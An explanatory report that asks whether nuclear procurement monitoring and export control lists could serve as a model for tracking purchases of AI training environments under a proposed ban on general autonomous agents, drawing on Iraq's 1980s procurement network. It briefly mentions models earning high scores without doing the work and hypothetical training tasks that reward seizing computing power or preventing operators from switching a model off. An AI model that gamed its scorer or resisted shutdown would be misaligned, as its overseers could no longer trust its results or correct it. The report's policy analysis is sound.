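# Nuclear procurement monitoring as a model for tracking AI training data

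## What could purchases reveal about a forbidden project?

Nuclear procurement monitoring means watching trade for signs that a state is secretly trying to build nuclear weapons. National intelligence agencies do it, and so does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear facilities. Their analysts look at orders for materials, machines, software and technical help, and try to work out who the real buyer is and what each order is for.

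A similar problem could arise in artificial intelligence. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to permit AI tools for particular jobs but forbid general systems that act on their own. A developer that secretly broke such a rule might have to buy training material for its model from outside companies. No government has such a rule in force, so any claim that purchase records would expose the developer is based on precedent.

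### What a nuclear weapons programme needs

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A state can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural level. Modest enrichment produces reactor fuel, and continuing to a high level produces bomb material.

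Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) describe a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride gas inside. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall, and a circulating flow carries the lighter and heavier fractions to opposite ends. The ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium in one machine's product is only about 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in its waste, so engineers connect centrifuges in cascades, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Even first-generation machines reach weapons levels in 30 to 40 stages.

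Physics shapes what a centrifuge programme has to buy. A centrifuge's output rises steeply with the speed of its rotor wall, and the top speed is roughly v = √(σ/ρ), where σ is the tensile strength of the rotor material and ρ is its density. A programme therefore needs material that is both strong and light, and enough of it for every machine. The first complete cascade that Iran tested, in 2006, had 164 centrifuges.

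Purchases matter in large part because outsiders have much less evidence of the plant once it is running. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food services facility, while the older gaseous-diffusion plants needed 10,000. Its pipes leak so little gas that nobody can detect the leak from more than a few kilometres away. Wood and his co-authors conclude that finding a covert plant by these signs is impractical unless the searchers already know where it is.

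Most of the rules come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards. It also bars all parties from supplying them with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless safeguards cover the material. Article IV protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty therefore allows centrifuges, even though a plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

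Safeguards are the technical measures by which the IAEA checks that states keep this promise. The IAEA says safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, which inspectors then measure, count and film. According to Baker, the system originally concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information.

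Many of the goods a weapons programme needs are dual-use items, meaning goods, software or know-how with both ordinary and weapons uses. Mead reports in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* that IAEA analysts look case by case at potential dual-use items, including carbon fibre, lasers, mass spectrometers and pressure transducers. An official learns little from a product's name alone. The end user, who finally receives the item, and the end use, what that party does with it, matter more. A buyer with something to hide puts middlemen between itself and the supplier. The buyers, middlemen and suppliers together form a procurement network.

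Syria's purchases of the mineral barite show how procurement records can cast doubt on a stated end use. Baker quotes a report in which the IAEA judged it very likely that Syria had attempted to build a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after the building at Dair Alzour, the suspected reactor site, was destroyed.

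### What an AI agent trains on

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions on its own, such as opening files, running code or clicking buttons. Developers now teach models much of this skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make successful strategies more likely.

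The practice takes place in a training environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of an Excel clone. It has three parts:

- the simulated software, here a working imitation of a spreadsheet program;
- the tasks, such as "make a pivot table that shows revenue by region from this raw data";
- the scorer, a program that compares the model's table with a reference solution.

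Some people in the industry count the tasks and the scorer separately from the environment. A model might attempt the pivot table 64 times and succeed twice. The training program then compares the successes with the failures and favours whatever the successes had in common. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the program has nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. The tasks must therefore be hard but possible, and the scorer must be difficult to fool, because models find ways to earn a high score without doing the work.

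This makes good environments scarce. Barber and Denain call creating them a key bottleneck because, without varied, high-quality tasks, a developer that uses more computing power on reinforcement learning risks wasting much of it. Task writing, the paid work of devising problems and scoring rules, takes people who know the job, and managing those people is harder than finding them. Developers do part of this work themselves and buy part of it from data vendors, companies that sell tasks, environments or expert-written examples. Demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as expense reports and customer records, and for longer tasks that run across several programs. A general office agent would need to practice on such tasks.

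### What a tools-only limit would forbid

A tools-only limit is a proposed rule that allows narrow AI tools and forbids general autonomous agents. Aguirre (2025) states the idea most clearly in *Keep the Future Human*. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that governments stop developers from combining all three at or above top human level. A system with only one or two of these properties could still be very capable. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without threatening human control.

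Some agents could be permitted as well as tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on safer designs for advanced AI, discusses narrow agents such as self-driving cars, which developers might operate safely if they restrict both the training data and the actions open to the system. On that view, a developer of self-driving cars could lawfully buy a simulated road, and a developer that sells a spreadsheet assistant could lawfully buy a simulated spreadsheet. Suspicion would have to rest on breadth, as when one buyer acquires practice tasks in spreadsheets, email, programming, procurement and negotiation, along with tasks that combine them.

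Aguirre proposes to count and cap computing power rather than police training data, because a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Monitoring purchases of environments would be an addition to his scheme, useful mainly if a project could obtain its chips legitimately and then train something it had not declared.

Neither the bills now before legislatures nor OpenAI's own proposal sets a tools-only limit. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom against superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The American one would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. The House and Senate versions both went to committee, and neither has become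 law (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insists that developers should keep building smarter AI.

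### The argument for watching purchases

Matti Tarvainen, who headed the IAEA's trade analysis unit, put the nuclear case compactly in the agency's bulletin. Developers of a secret programme need to buy sensitive items on the open market, and so they leave traces that analysts can read as early signs, as Tarvainen (2009), in *Unfair Trade*, explains. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A secret project needs particular inputs.
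2. It cannot make all of them itself.
3. The suppliers of the rest see its orders.
4. Someone who sees several of those orders together can infer their purpose.

**Particular inputs.** This step assumes that the project's needs differ from everyone else's. That is fairly true of centrifuge rotors, because physics limits the materials they can be made from, but it is less true of AI purchases. The 2024 survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* considers using financial records to check compliance, but warns that many AI-related purchases have legitimate alternative uses. A spreadsheet environment is among the most ordinary AI purchases.

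**Not everything can be home-made.** The most serious challenge to this claim in the nuclear case is *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), by a co-author of the *Physics Today* article. It argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could catch. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Kemp says a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

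Kemp's evidence is about what states can do, but several of them bought anyway. Iran received centrifuge blueprints and components from abroad in 1987, Libya bought from the same source, and Iraq relied on German engineers. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A project that makes everything itself may lose time or need skills it lacks, so many projects will prefer to buy. A project that knows it is being watched may accept the delay.

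AI developers can already write training tasks themselves instead of buying them. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" as developers build up their own data teams. One reason is to keep training priorities confidential, and a developer hiding a forbidden project would have even more reason to do so. Monitoring purchases would therefore work best against a project too small or too hurried to write its own tasks.

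Suppliers see what a buyer orders, but not always what the order is for. Marinova (2014) notes in *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* that IAEA analysts get records of enquiries to expert suppliers from several member states, and that those enquiries may not properly declare the intended end use. Middlemen make it harder to connect an order to its end user. Still, a specialist manufacturer can often tell when a specification makes no sense for the stated purpose. Even an order that the manufacturer turns down is informative, so the IAEA asks states for refused exports and unfulfilled enquiries as well as completed sales.

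A data vendor knows in great detail what it sells, since its own staff may have written every task, but it often does not know how customers use it. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing worked examples, the founder thought the question would be "pretty hard to answer". A vendor also may not see what the same customer buys from its competitors.

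**Several orders together show the purpose.** This works only if somebody collects the orders and the combination is rarer than the individual orders. In Libya's case, the IAEA had picked up what Tarvainen calls weak indications, but nobody there clearly understood whether they mattered. The agency set up its trade analysis unit in November 2004, the year after Libya's programme came to light. Its analysts now compare states' declarations with customs statistics and other records, looking for mismatches in quantities, dates, addresses and recipients.

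Why the combination matters is easiest to see with numbers, which here are invented. Take a base rate, the share of all buyers that really belong to a forbidden project, of one in 10,000. Suppose that a forbidden project is ten times as likely as an ordinary buyer to order a certain item. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is from a forbidden project.

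One such order raises the odds to about 1 to 1,000, so the buyer is still almost certainly innocent. Three such orders, if independent, multiply the odds by 1,000 and bring them to about 1 to 10, which would justify a question to the buyer but not an accusation. However, the orders may not be independent. Ordinary factories also buy things in sets, and an ordinary AI company that wants spreadsheet tasks probably wants email tasks too, so each further order would raise the odds by less than this calculation assumes.

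### Denying, detecting and proving

People who recommend watching purchases may want to deny a project an input, detect from outside that the project probably exists, or prove that it broke a rule, to a standard that other governments or a court will accept. Evidence that supports one of these results may not support another.

Kemp's argument is strongest against denial. If a state can build the machine from uncontrolled materials, refusing it the controlled ones at most delays it. Detection can still work, because a trade analyst needs to find only some traces of the project and does not have to block anything. The two aims can support each other, as when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary club of exporting states, shares refusals among its members so that a rejected buyer cannot simply try another one. But they can also conflict, because an intelligence service that wants to know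 where a shipment ends up may prefer that the seller accept the order.

Wood, Glaser and Kemp write that IAEA safeguards are meant to detect misuse early enough for governments to intervene, not to prevent proliferation themselves. A centrifuge plant designed for reactor fuel can begin turning its product into weapons material within days, and even an accurate warning is of little use if it arrives after that.

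Purchase records seldom prove that a forbidden project exists. Baker describes such sources as "often suggestive but not decisive or internationally credible", since a document from a foreign intelligence service might be a forgery. In the nuclear system, an odd transaction leads to a question and perhaps then an inspection, where inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for unexplained nuclear particles. Formally, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving diversion if it cannot verify compliance, though in practice it appears to wait for clear evidence of a serious breach.

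*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another's compliance, notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. It proposes national intelligence and whistleblower programmes as sources for AI as well. An AI inspector following up such a tip would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector taking swipe samples. Software is quick to change or hide, and a folder of practice tasks shows only that a model could have been trained on them. To check whether it was, the inspector would need the training logs or the model itself, and an agreement would have to grant access to them before the suspicion arose.

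## What do nuclear control lists name, and could a list name training environments?

A control list is a catalogue of goods, software and know-how that companies need a government licence to export. Countries that export nuclear technology keep two kinds. A trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, and exporting one triggers a demand for international safeguards. A dual-use list covers items that also have ordinary uses, and identifies the worrying versions by measurements such as diameter, temperature and pressure. A list of training environments could likewise either describe what an environment is made for or set limits on something measurable about it.

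### Items made for nuclear use

The NPT's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, but the treaty doesn't define that phrase. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chair, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The IAEA published the committee's first trigger list in September 1974. The committee is informal and its decisions are not binding under international law, so each member applies them through its own export laws. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the committee's own history.

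The list sets conditions on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. Such a state, when it buys a listed item from a member, must accept IAEA safeguards on the item and on the nuclear material it helps to produce. That material must not go into weapons, and any other such state that later receives the item must accept safeguards too.

An annex describes the items in detail, and members have lengthened it as the technology has changed. They added heavy-water plants in 1978 and more detail on gas centrifuges in 1984. Their largest expansion, in 1994, added equipment for several other enrichment methods. They have also narrowed some entries. Since November 2025, the list has covered heavy water only when it is for use in a nuclear reactor. The committee now has 39 members, and its current list is the November 2025 text, INFCIRC/209/Rev.6.

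The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a response to India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of technology that Canada and the United States had supplied. Seven supplier states started meeting in London the following year. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, they did not simply build on the Zangger Committee because France, a major exporter, had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules tied to that treaty. The new group published its own guidelines and trigger list in 1978. Since 1992 its members have also set a stricter condition than the committee's, requiring any non-nuclear-weapon state that wants significant new supplies to have safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities.

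### How a dual-use entry works

Trigger lists leave out the machines and materials that ordinary factories use. British officials in the 1970s called these "grey area" goods. According to Stewart, the suppliers never seriously discussed controlling them before their meetings lapsed in 1977. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, devices that control the current fed to electric motors, for an enrichment plant. Inverters also run lifts, and only those with a particularly high operating frequency suit centrifuges. Because the suppliers had no common list of such goods, Britain had to ask other manufacturing countries one by one to stop the sales, and the controls that followed were slow and patchy.

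The group agreed a dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought unlisted goods for a secret programme. The list had about 65 items and took effect on 1 January 1993, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. It is definitive, unlike the trigger list, which is illustrative and can cover an item that does not exactly match a description. The dual-use entries are narrow because the group wants to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

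Entry 2.A.3, on composite tubes, is a good example. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) prints the old and new versions side by side, with the reasons for each change. Under the new version, the entry covers a tube that meets all of these conditions:

- its inside diameter is between 75 and 650 mm;
- its wall is no more than 12 mm thick;
- it contains one of the fibres, or resin-soaked carbon materials, that entry 2.C.7 specifies.

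A tube that meets these conditions could be a centrifuge rotor, so it deserves attention whatever the customer calls it. An exporter can check a tube against the entry with a measuring tool and the material's data sheet. A carbon-fibre fishing rod is too narrow to qualify, and the entry no longer covers thick-walled pipes.

A tube that meets the conditions needs a licence, which the government may well grant. Before approving a sale, the exporting government should obtain a statement of what the buyer will do with the item and where, and an assurance that it will not go into a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded plant. Officials should also ask whether the item suits the stated end use, and whether that use makes sense for the end user. For instance, a maker of industrial rollers might have good reason to order the tubes, but an order from a dairy would need an explanation.

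A buyer might still get round an entry by ordering the same thing in another form. The list begins with general notes that try to prevent this, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) gives that year's version. Second-hand items count the same as new ones. If an unlisted machine contains a listed component, governments should control the whole machine when the component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Officials weigh the quantity, value and know-how involved to decide whether a component is the principal element. A crate of cheap pumps, each built around an expensive composite tube, would therefore need a licence even though the pumps are not on the list.

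Sales of an item in pieces are harder to control. Under the notes, each government is asked to do what it can to stop the sale of component parts from defeating the controls. Governments also commit to keep looking for a workable definition of a component part, so the group still had none more than 25 years after it first adopted the list.

The notes also cover know-how. Technology directly tied to a listed item should get as much scrutiny as the item itself, as far as national law permits. The controls do not apply to basic scientific research, information in the public domain, or software that shops sell without restriction and customers can install without much help.

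### Changing the lists and sharing refusals

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, and it can change its lists only if all of them agree. A group of technical experts drafts most of the changes. According to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a Vienna research centre, the experts write entries for new technology and discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. The governments then decide on the changes at an annual meeting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says it posts the agreed changes on its website each year and the IAEA publishes a consolidated text every three years. The trigger-list guidelines had reached Revision 14 by the time Stewart wrote his history, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group last announced an update to its dual-use list in July 2025.

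This process can be slow. In a review from 2010 to 2013 that produced 54 amendments, the group raised the maximum centrifuge diameter on its trigger list from 400 to 650 mm. It did not make the matching change to the dual-use entry for composite tubes until 2023. For ten years, that entry did not cover a 500 mm tube, although the group already recognised that a centrifuge could be that wide.

National law adds a further delay, because a change has no legal force in a country until its government adopts it. The United States amended its own list on 18 August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* traces some of those changes to the group's June 2019 meeting. Governments can also add items without waiting for international agreement. The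 University of Liège (2025) reports that the European Union's 2025 list includes items that EU members endorsed after the international export control groups had failed to agree on them unanimously.

Each government decides its own licence applications, not the group as a whole. When one government refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, and they have agreed not to approve such a transfer without consulting it first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this the "no undercut policy". It protects a cautious government from losing the sale to a less cautious member, although the government that refused cannot veto the transfer. Stewart writes that notices circulated slowly at first and that by 1994 members were moving to a computerised system.

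The group says its members have refused exports to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals have involved states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Governments normally have no refusal notices to share about items that need no licence, because sellers have no reason to apply for one.

### Three purchase orders

Suppose that a tools-only limit were in force and a government wanted to put training environments on a control list. Three invented orders to data vendors show how the two methods would work:

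| Order | Time a skilled person needs per task | Programs used in a task | Occupations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated office with email, spreadsheets, a calendar and customer records | 4 hours | 6 | 4 |
| 5,000 software bug fixes, scored by automatic tests | 30 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| 40,000 medical scans on which doctors have marked tumours | 5 minutes | 0 | 1 |

The model that learns from the scans only has to mark where a tumour might be in an image. In the other two orders, the model has to act by opening files, changing them and checking the result.

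None of the orders reveals the buyer's project. A company with a lawful bookkeeping assistant might order the simulated office, and one with a lawful coding tool might order the bug fixes. A secret project to build a general agent might order both. The scans look like material for a narrow diagnostic tool, but such a project could also use them to teach its agent some medicine.

### Asking what an environment was designed for

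The trigger-list method would require a licence for any training environment "especially designed or prepared" for a forbidden purpose. Which environments it covers would depend on how the drafters describe that purpose.

They might write "for training AI agents". The simulated office and the bug fixes would then need a licence, because a model has to act to complete those tasks, but the scans would not. However, this wording would wrongly require a licence for the bug fixes when the buyer was making an ordinary coding tool, and for the office when the buyer was making a bookkeeping assistant. It would cover much of the lawful trade in training environments and leave licensing officers to work out which customers were a concern.

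If the drafters instead wrote "for training general autonomous agents", the bug fixes would not be controlled, even when a forbidden project was buying them. Whether the phrase covered the simulated office would be open to dispute, because its vendor could truthfully say that it had built the office for anyone who wanted to train or test office software. The office files would be identical whether the customer was training a bookkeeping assistant or a general agent. The maker of a centrifuge rotor has no such excuse, because the rotor's shape and material suit very few other jobs.

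Custom orders would give officials more evidence of a buyer's purpose. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that developers select, label and structure training data with a goal in mind, so the data set shows signs of what they intended. It also says many arms producers commission their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish. Similarly, an order for tasks in twenty occupations, with a requirement that the model move between them without human approval, would be good evidence that the buyer was developing a general agent. But a careful buyer could leave out that requirement and buy ready-made sets.

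The drafters could also copy the new entry for heavy water and control an environment only when it is for use in training a general agent. That would exempt the bookkeeping company, but the entry would then depend on what the customer says it plans to do. Heavy water has the same weakness, but officials can at least ask which reactor it is for and whether inspectors visit that reactor. They have no similar check for a folder of office tasks, because it has no fixed destination.

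### Setting a threshold

The dual-use method would avoid questions of purpose and measure the environment itself. An entry modelled on the one for composite tubes might cover any set of training tasks that meets all of these conditions:

- a skilled person would need at least two hours for the typical task;
- a task involves at least five programs;
- the set covers at least three occupations.

The simulated office meets all three, while the bug fixes and the scans meet none. This seems better than the result of either version of the "designed for" test, because the entry picks out the broadest and longest tasks without anyone having to guess at motives.

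The entry would still cover some harmless orders and miss some that matter. The bookkeeping company would need a licence for its simulated office, but this would only be an inconvenience, because officials could grant it. A missed order would be more serious. The bug fixes and the scans would pass without a licence even if the buyer were a forbidden project. The entry applies to each order separately, so it doesn't account for one buyer placing several.

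Splitting an order would be easy too. The vendor could sell the simulated office as four sets, one per occupation, so that none covered three occupations. Or the buyer could get email tasks from one vendor and spreadsheet tasks from another. Drafters would need a note on component parts, which nuclear suppliers have struggled to define even for physical equipment. The buyer of a dismantled machine has to reassemble it, but someone who buys four sets of tasks can train a model on all of them with little extra work. That buyer would still need another source for tasks that span several occupations.

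Lowering the limits would catch more of these purchases. If a set needed a licence when it met any one condition instead of all three, and the time limit were 20 minutes, the bug fixes would need a licence. So would most other practice tasks that are at all difficult, including those that lawful toolmakers buy.

The measurements are also less reliable than the width of a tube. Two accountants may take quite different times over the same set of accounts, and a vendor could cut a four-hour task into eight half-hour tasks, each starting where the last one ended. Programs are also hard to count, because the command line in the bug-fix order counts as one program but lets the model run many others. The number of occupations depends on whether the person counting treats payroll and invoicing as one job or two.

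**How quickly the threshold would age.** Since practice tasks must stay hard for the model, they tend to get longer as models improve. Suppose that the typical bug-fix task now takes a skilled person 30 minutes, and that this length doubles every six months. The time after which it reaches a limit L is

time to reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(L ÷ present length).

If task length doubles every six months, an ordinary coding tool would be training on tasks that meet a two-hour time condition in 6 × log₂(4), or 12, months. If the length doubled only every two years, this would take four years.

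These rates are invented, but some changes to nuclear controls agreed in June 2019 did take about four years to reach American law. With a doubling every six months, the 30-minute task would become a 128-hour task in that time, and the two-hour limit would be almost useless for identifying unusual purchases. By contrast, the largest diameter in the entry for composite tubes has risen only once since the 400 mm limit, by about 60 percent.

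Age would weaken the conditions in a different way. The time condition would no longer exclude much, so the entry would depend mainly on the counts of programs and occupations, which are easy to manipulate. The bug fixes would still fall outside the entry if a set had to meet all three conditions, because they involve only three programs and one occupation.

Raising the time limit to eight hours to spare ordinary companies would also remove controls on the shorter tasks that worried officials when they wrote the entry. A model that learned to work alone on two-hour tasks does not become safer just because other developers have moved on to longer ones. By contrast, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended the controlled range for composite tubes to 650 mm, it kept the lower limit at 75 mm, so the narrower tubes remained under control.

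Officials could tie the limit to the abilities of current models instead of setting a fixed number of hours. Somebody would then have to test new models regularly and publish the results, and whether a product needed a licence could change from one month to the next. Each rise in the limit would also release older tasks from control, as a manual increase would.

Public release would weaken any of these entries. If officials kept the nuclear list's public-domain exemption, an environment posted online without restrictions would need no licence. The bug-fix order is especially vulnerable because programmers publish a lot of code along with the record of their corrections. A developer with competent staff could build a similar set from this material without placing an order.

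### Data made for a particular weapon

In *Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, Stewart (2022) of the James Martin Center, a nonproliferation institute in the United States, has already proposed controls on some training data. Because machine learning software libraries are open to everyone and he considers the hardware fairly generic, he recommends that governments concentrate on training data developed for a specific military or weapons-of-mass-destruction use, and on the resulting models. His example is a data set for identifying tanks in video from reconnaissance aircraft.

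The center repeats the recommendation in a later guide for companies, *Artificial Intelligence (Machine Learning)*. The guide advises developers of such data to protect it against theft and to consult the authorities before posting it online, since posting could count as an export.

Stewart's description of the hardware is dated, and Aguirre's plan to cap computing power relies on the chips being specialised. But the argument about data does not depend on the claim about hardware. Labelled overhead pictures of tanks have few buyers outside the military, and an official who opened the files could see what they were for, as with a centrifuge rotor.

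Existing rules might already cover some data of this kind. SIPRI says that training data could count as controlled technology if it is "required" for a listed item to achieve the performance that put it on the list. Software can be controlled if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for such an item. Governments interpret these phrases differently, and SIPRI suggests that they publish guidance on when data and models qualify.

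This approach works poorly for a general-purpose agent, because the agent has no specific end use that the data could reveal. A tools-only limit bans such an agent for the breadth of its abilities, even though each ability may be harmless on its own.

A government could try to solve this by listing the general agent and controlling any data "required" to produce one. It would be hard to show that a particular data set met that test, because a project that could not buy one simulated office could use another, or replace some of the office tasks with tasks from shops and call centres. SIPRI makes a similar point about basic learning algorithms, which in most cases would fail the "required" test because they have so many applications. It also warns that controlling all widely applicable training data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

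The closest equivalent to the tank pictures would be a set of tasks that rewards a model for conduct no ordinary product needs, such as obtaining computing power without permission or preventing its operators from switching it off. The scoring rules would show the purpose, and a list could describe such tasks fairly precisely. Safety researchers might also want them to test whether models behave this way, so officials would have to license the sales and check the end users. But a project could train a capable general office agent without ordering these tasks, and listing them would not control its other purchases.

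## Why did Iraq's purchases go unrecognised before 1991?

During the 1980s Iraq secretly equipped itself to enrich uranium, although it had promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons. It bought machines, parts and know-how from companies in Europe, Japan and the United States. Some of the sales needed export licences, which officials often granted. The full extent of the programme came out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

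### Buying the tools to make centrifuges

Iraq's engineers realised early on that they could not make the parts of a modern centrifuge accurately enough. Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001), a set of case studies by an American proliferation analyst, describes their plan to buy parts for 50 centrifuges from European companies, along with the machinery to make more at home and enough special materials for a few thousand centrifuges. *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s*, published by Albright's research institute, ISIS, reports that by late 1988 Iraq had detailed designs for many of the parts and a guide to the main suppliers. Iraq then decided to move quickly on Al Furat, a project to build its own centrifuge industry.

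The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that much of Iraq's secret effort went into acquiring unlisted dual-use items and using them to build items on the trigger list.

One such item was the flow-forming machine, which uses rollers to squeeze metal over a rotating core until it forms a thin-walled tube. The tube might become a gas cylinder, a missile casing or a centrifuge rotor. Iraq bought flow-forming machines from H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven employees. H&H's sales in 1984 were about one million Deutschmarks, and in 1987 Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million for machines to make missile tubes. Banks refused to finance the work, so an Iraqi company lent H&H the money and took half ownership of the firm. H&H later agreed to supply a machine for centrifuge rotors as well.

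The German export office had to approve these sales and nearly always issued permits, as Boureston and Russell report in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*. H&H had told the office that the machines would make civilian products such as gas cylinders and lamp-posts.

### What each party could see

Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, which separate the isotopes by bending beams of charged uranium atoms. The iron for these magnets came from foundries abroad. The IAEA (1991) traced two orders to the same foundry in western Europe. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered six pieces, which the foundry shipped directly to Iraq. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 pieces. Six had the same specifications as the Iraqi order, and twelve were halves of the same shape. The foundry sent them to a German seaport, where shippers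 redirected them to their final destination.

This foundry had received both orders and could have noticed the match. But large pieces of iron were a plausible purchase for an electricity authority, and the inspectors accepted that the rough castings did not reveal their use. The foundry's managers also said they would have received a larger order if they could have met the deadline. The inspectors therefore suspected that other foundries had made more of the iron, in which case no single supplier knew how much Iraq was buying.

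Some makers of centrifuge equipment had much better evidence of its purpose. One supplied a welding machine with a special fixture to hold a rotor tube. Another supplied three large machine tools, two with fixtures for a particular job. The inspectors judged that suppliers of such equipment must have known what it was for or could reasonably have inferred it.

Licensing officials mostly had to rely on what the exporter wrote on the application. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, by the American arms-trade research group the Wisconsin Project, analyses a list of licences that the US Commerce Department released in March 1991. The list gives the equipment, date, value, Iraqi buyer and claimed end use for each licence. Between 1985 and 1990 the department licensed more than $1.5 billion worth of sensitive exports to Iraq, most of them dual-use. That figure includes goods useful for missiles as well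 as nuclear weapons, and some of the licensed goods may not have been shipped.

It is harder to establish what intelligence agencies knew. After the war, some governments gave UN inspectors very specific information about contacts between Iraqi agencies, middlemen and foreign suppliers. Those governments may have gathered some of it before the war, but having it in the 1990s does not prove that anyone understood it in the 1980s.

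### When suppliers became suspicious

In 1987 Iraq wanted equipment for a site where it could turn highly enriched uranium into weapons. Its commercial attaché in Bonn approached several German companies, which asked in detail what the equipment was for and warned him that it was sensitive and needed export licences. In August Iraq sent a delegation led by Khidir Hamza, then head of its weapon-building work. Hamza's aides told the companies Leybold and Degussa that they wanted a plant to melt, cast and machine tungsten.

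According to Hamza, one participant in the talks, whom Albright quotes, the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, and they helped find cover stories for some of it. The companies offered the equipment for about $120 million, but Iraq turned them down because its reviewers feared that a plant built by Germans could not stay secret and because the cost of the wider project was rising. After 1989 Iraq used the bid as a guide for buying the equipment piece by piece from several countries.

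Iraq gave up a large, conspicuous purchase because the companies' suspicions made it fear exposure, but it replaced the order with smaller ones that were harder to recognise.

Two years later, 22 members of the centrifuge programme attended a training course at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge cascades. An Interatom official became suspicious and told one of the Iraqi leaders that his colleagues were asking sensitive questions. The leader told them to be more careful. An intelligence service would have wanted to know about those questions, but the official's warning went to the buyers and helped them.

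Governments later adopted catch-all controls, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the seller knows it is meant for a forbidden use. However, the authorities still have to find out what the seller knows.

### How inspectors reconstructed the network

The IAEA set up an Action Team on 15 April 1991. Three days later, in its first declaration, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. In July, after inspectors had visited several sites, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment.

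Finding the suppliers took longer. In September inspectors obtained a large collection of documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities detained the team in a car park for four days. The first documents the inspectors translated had little about purchases. Iraqi staff had also removed manufacturers' name tags from equipment and filed away serial numbers. On one machine, somebody painted over the markings between two inspections.

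The inspectors could still examine the equipment and ask likely manufacturers about it. The foundry's managers, for example, gave them a drawing of the iron pieces, which the inspectors compared with drawings found in Iraq. By December 1991 the IAEA had firmly identified the makers of most of the equipment for producing and running centrifuges. It concluded that Iraq had built a "large, secure and highly successful procurement network". Over the following years the Action Team also obtained purchasing information from Iraq and checked it against supplier, trade and intelligence records. The IAEA reported that experts from several countries helped to study a later cache of centrifuge drawings and correspondence.

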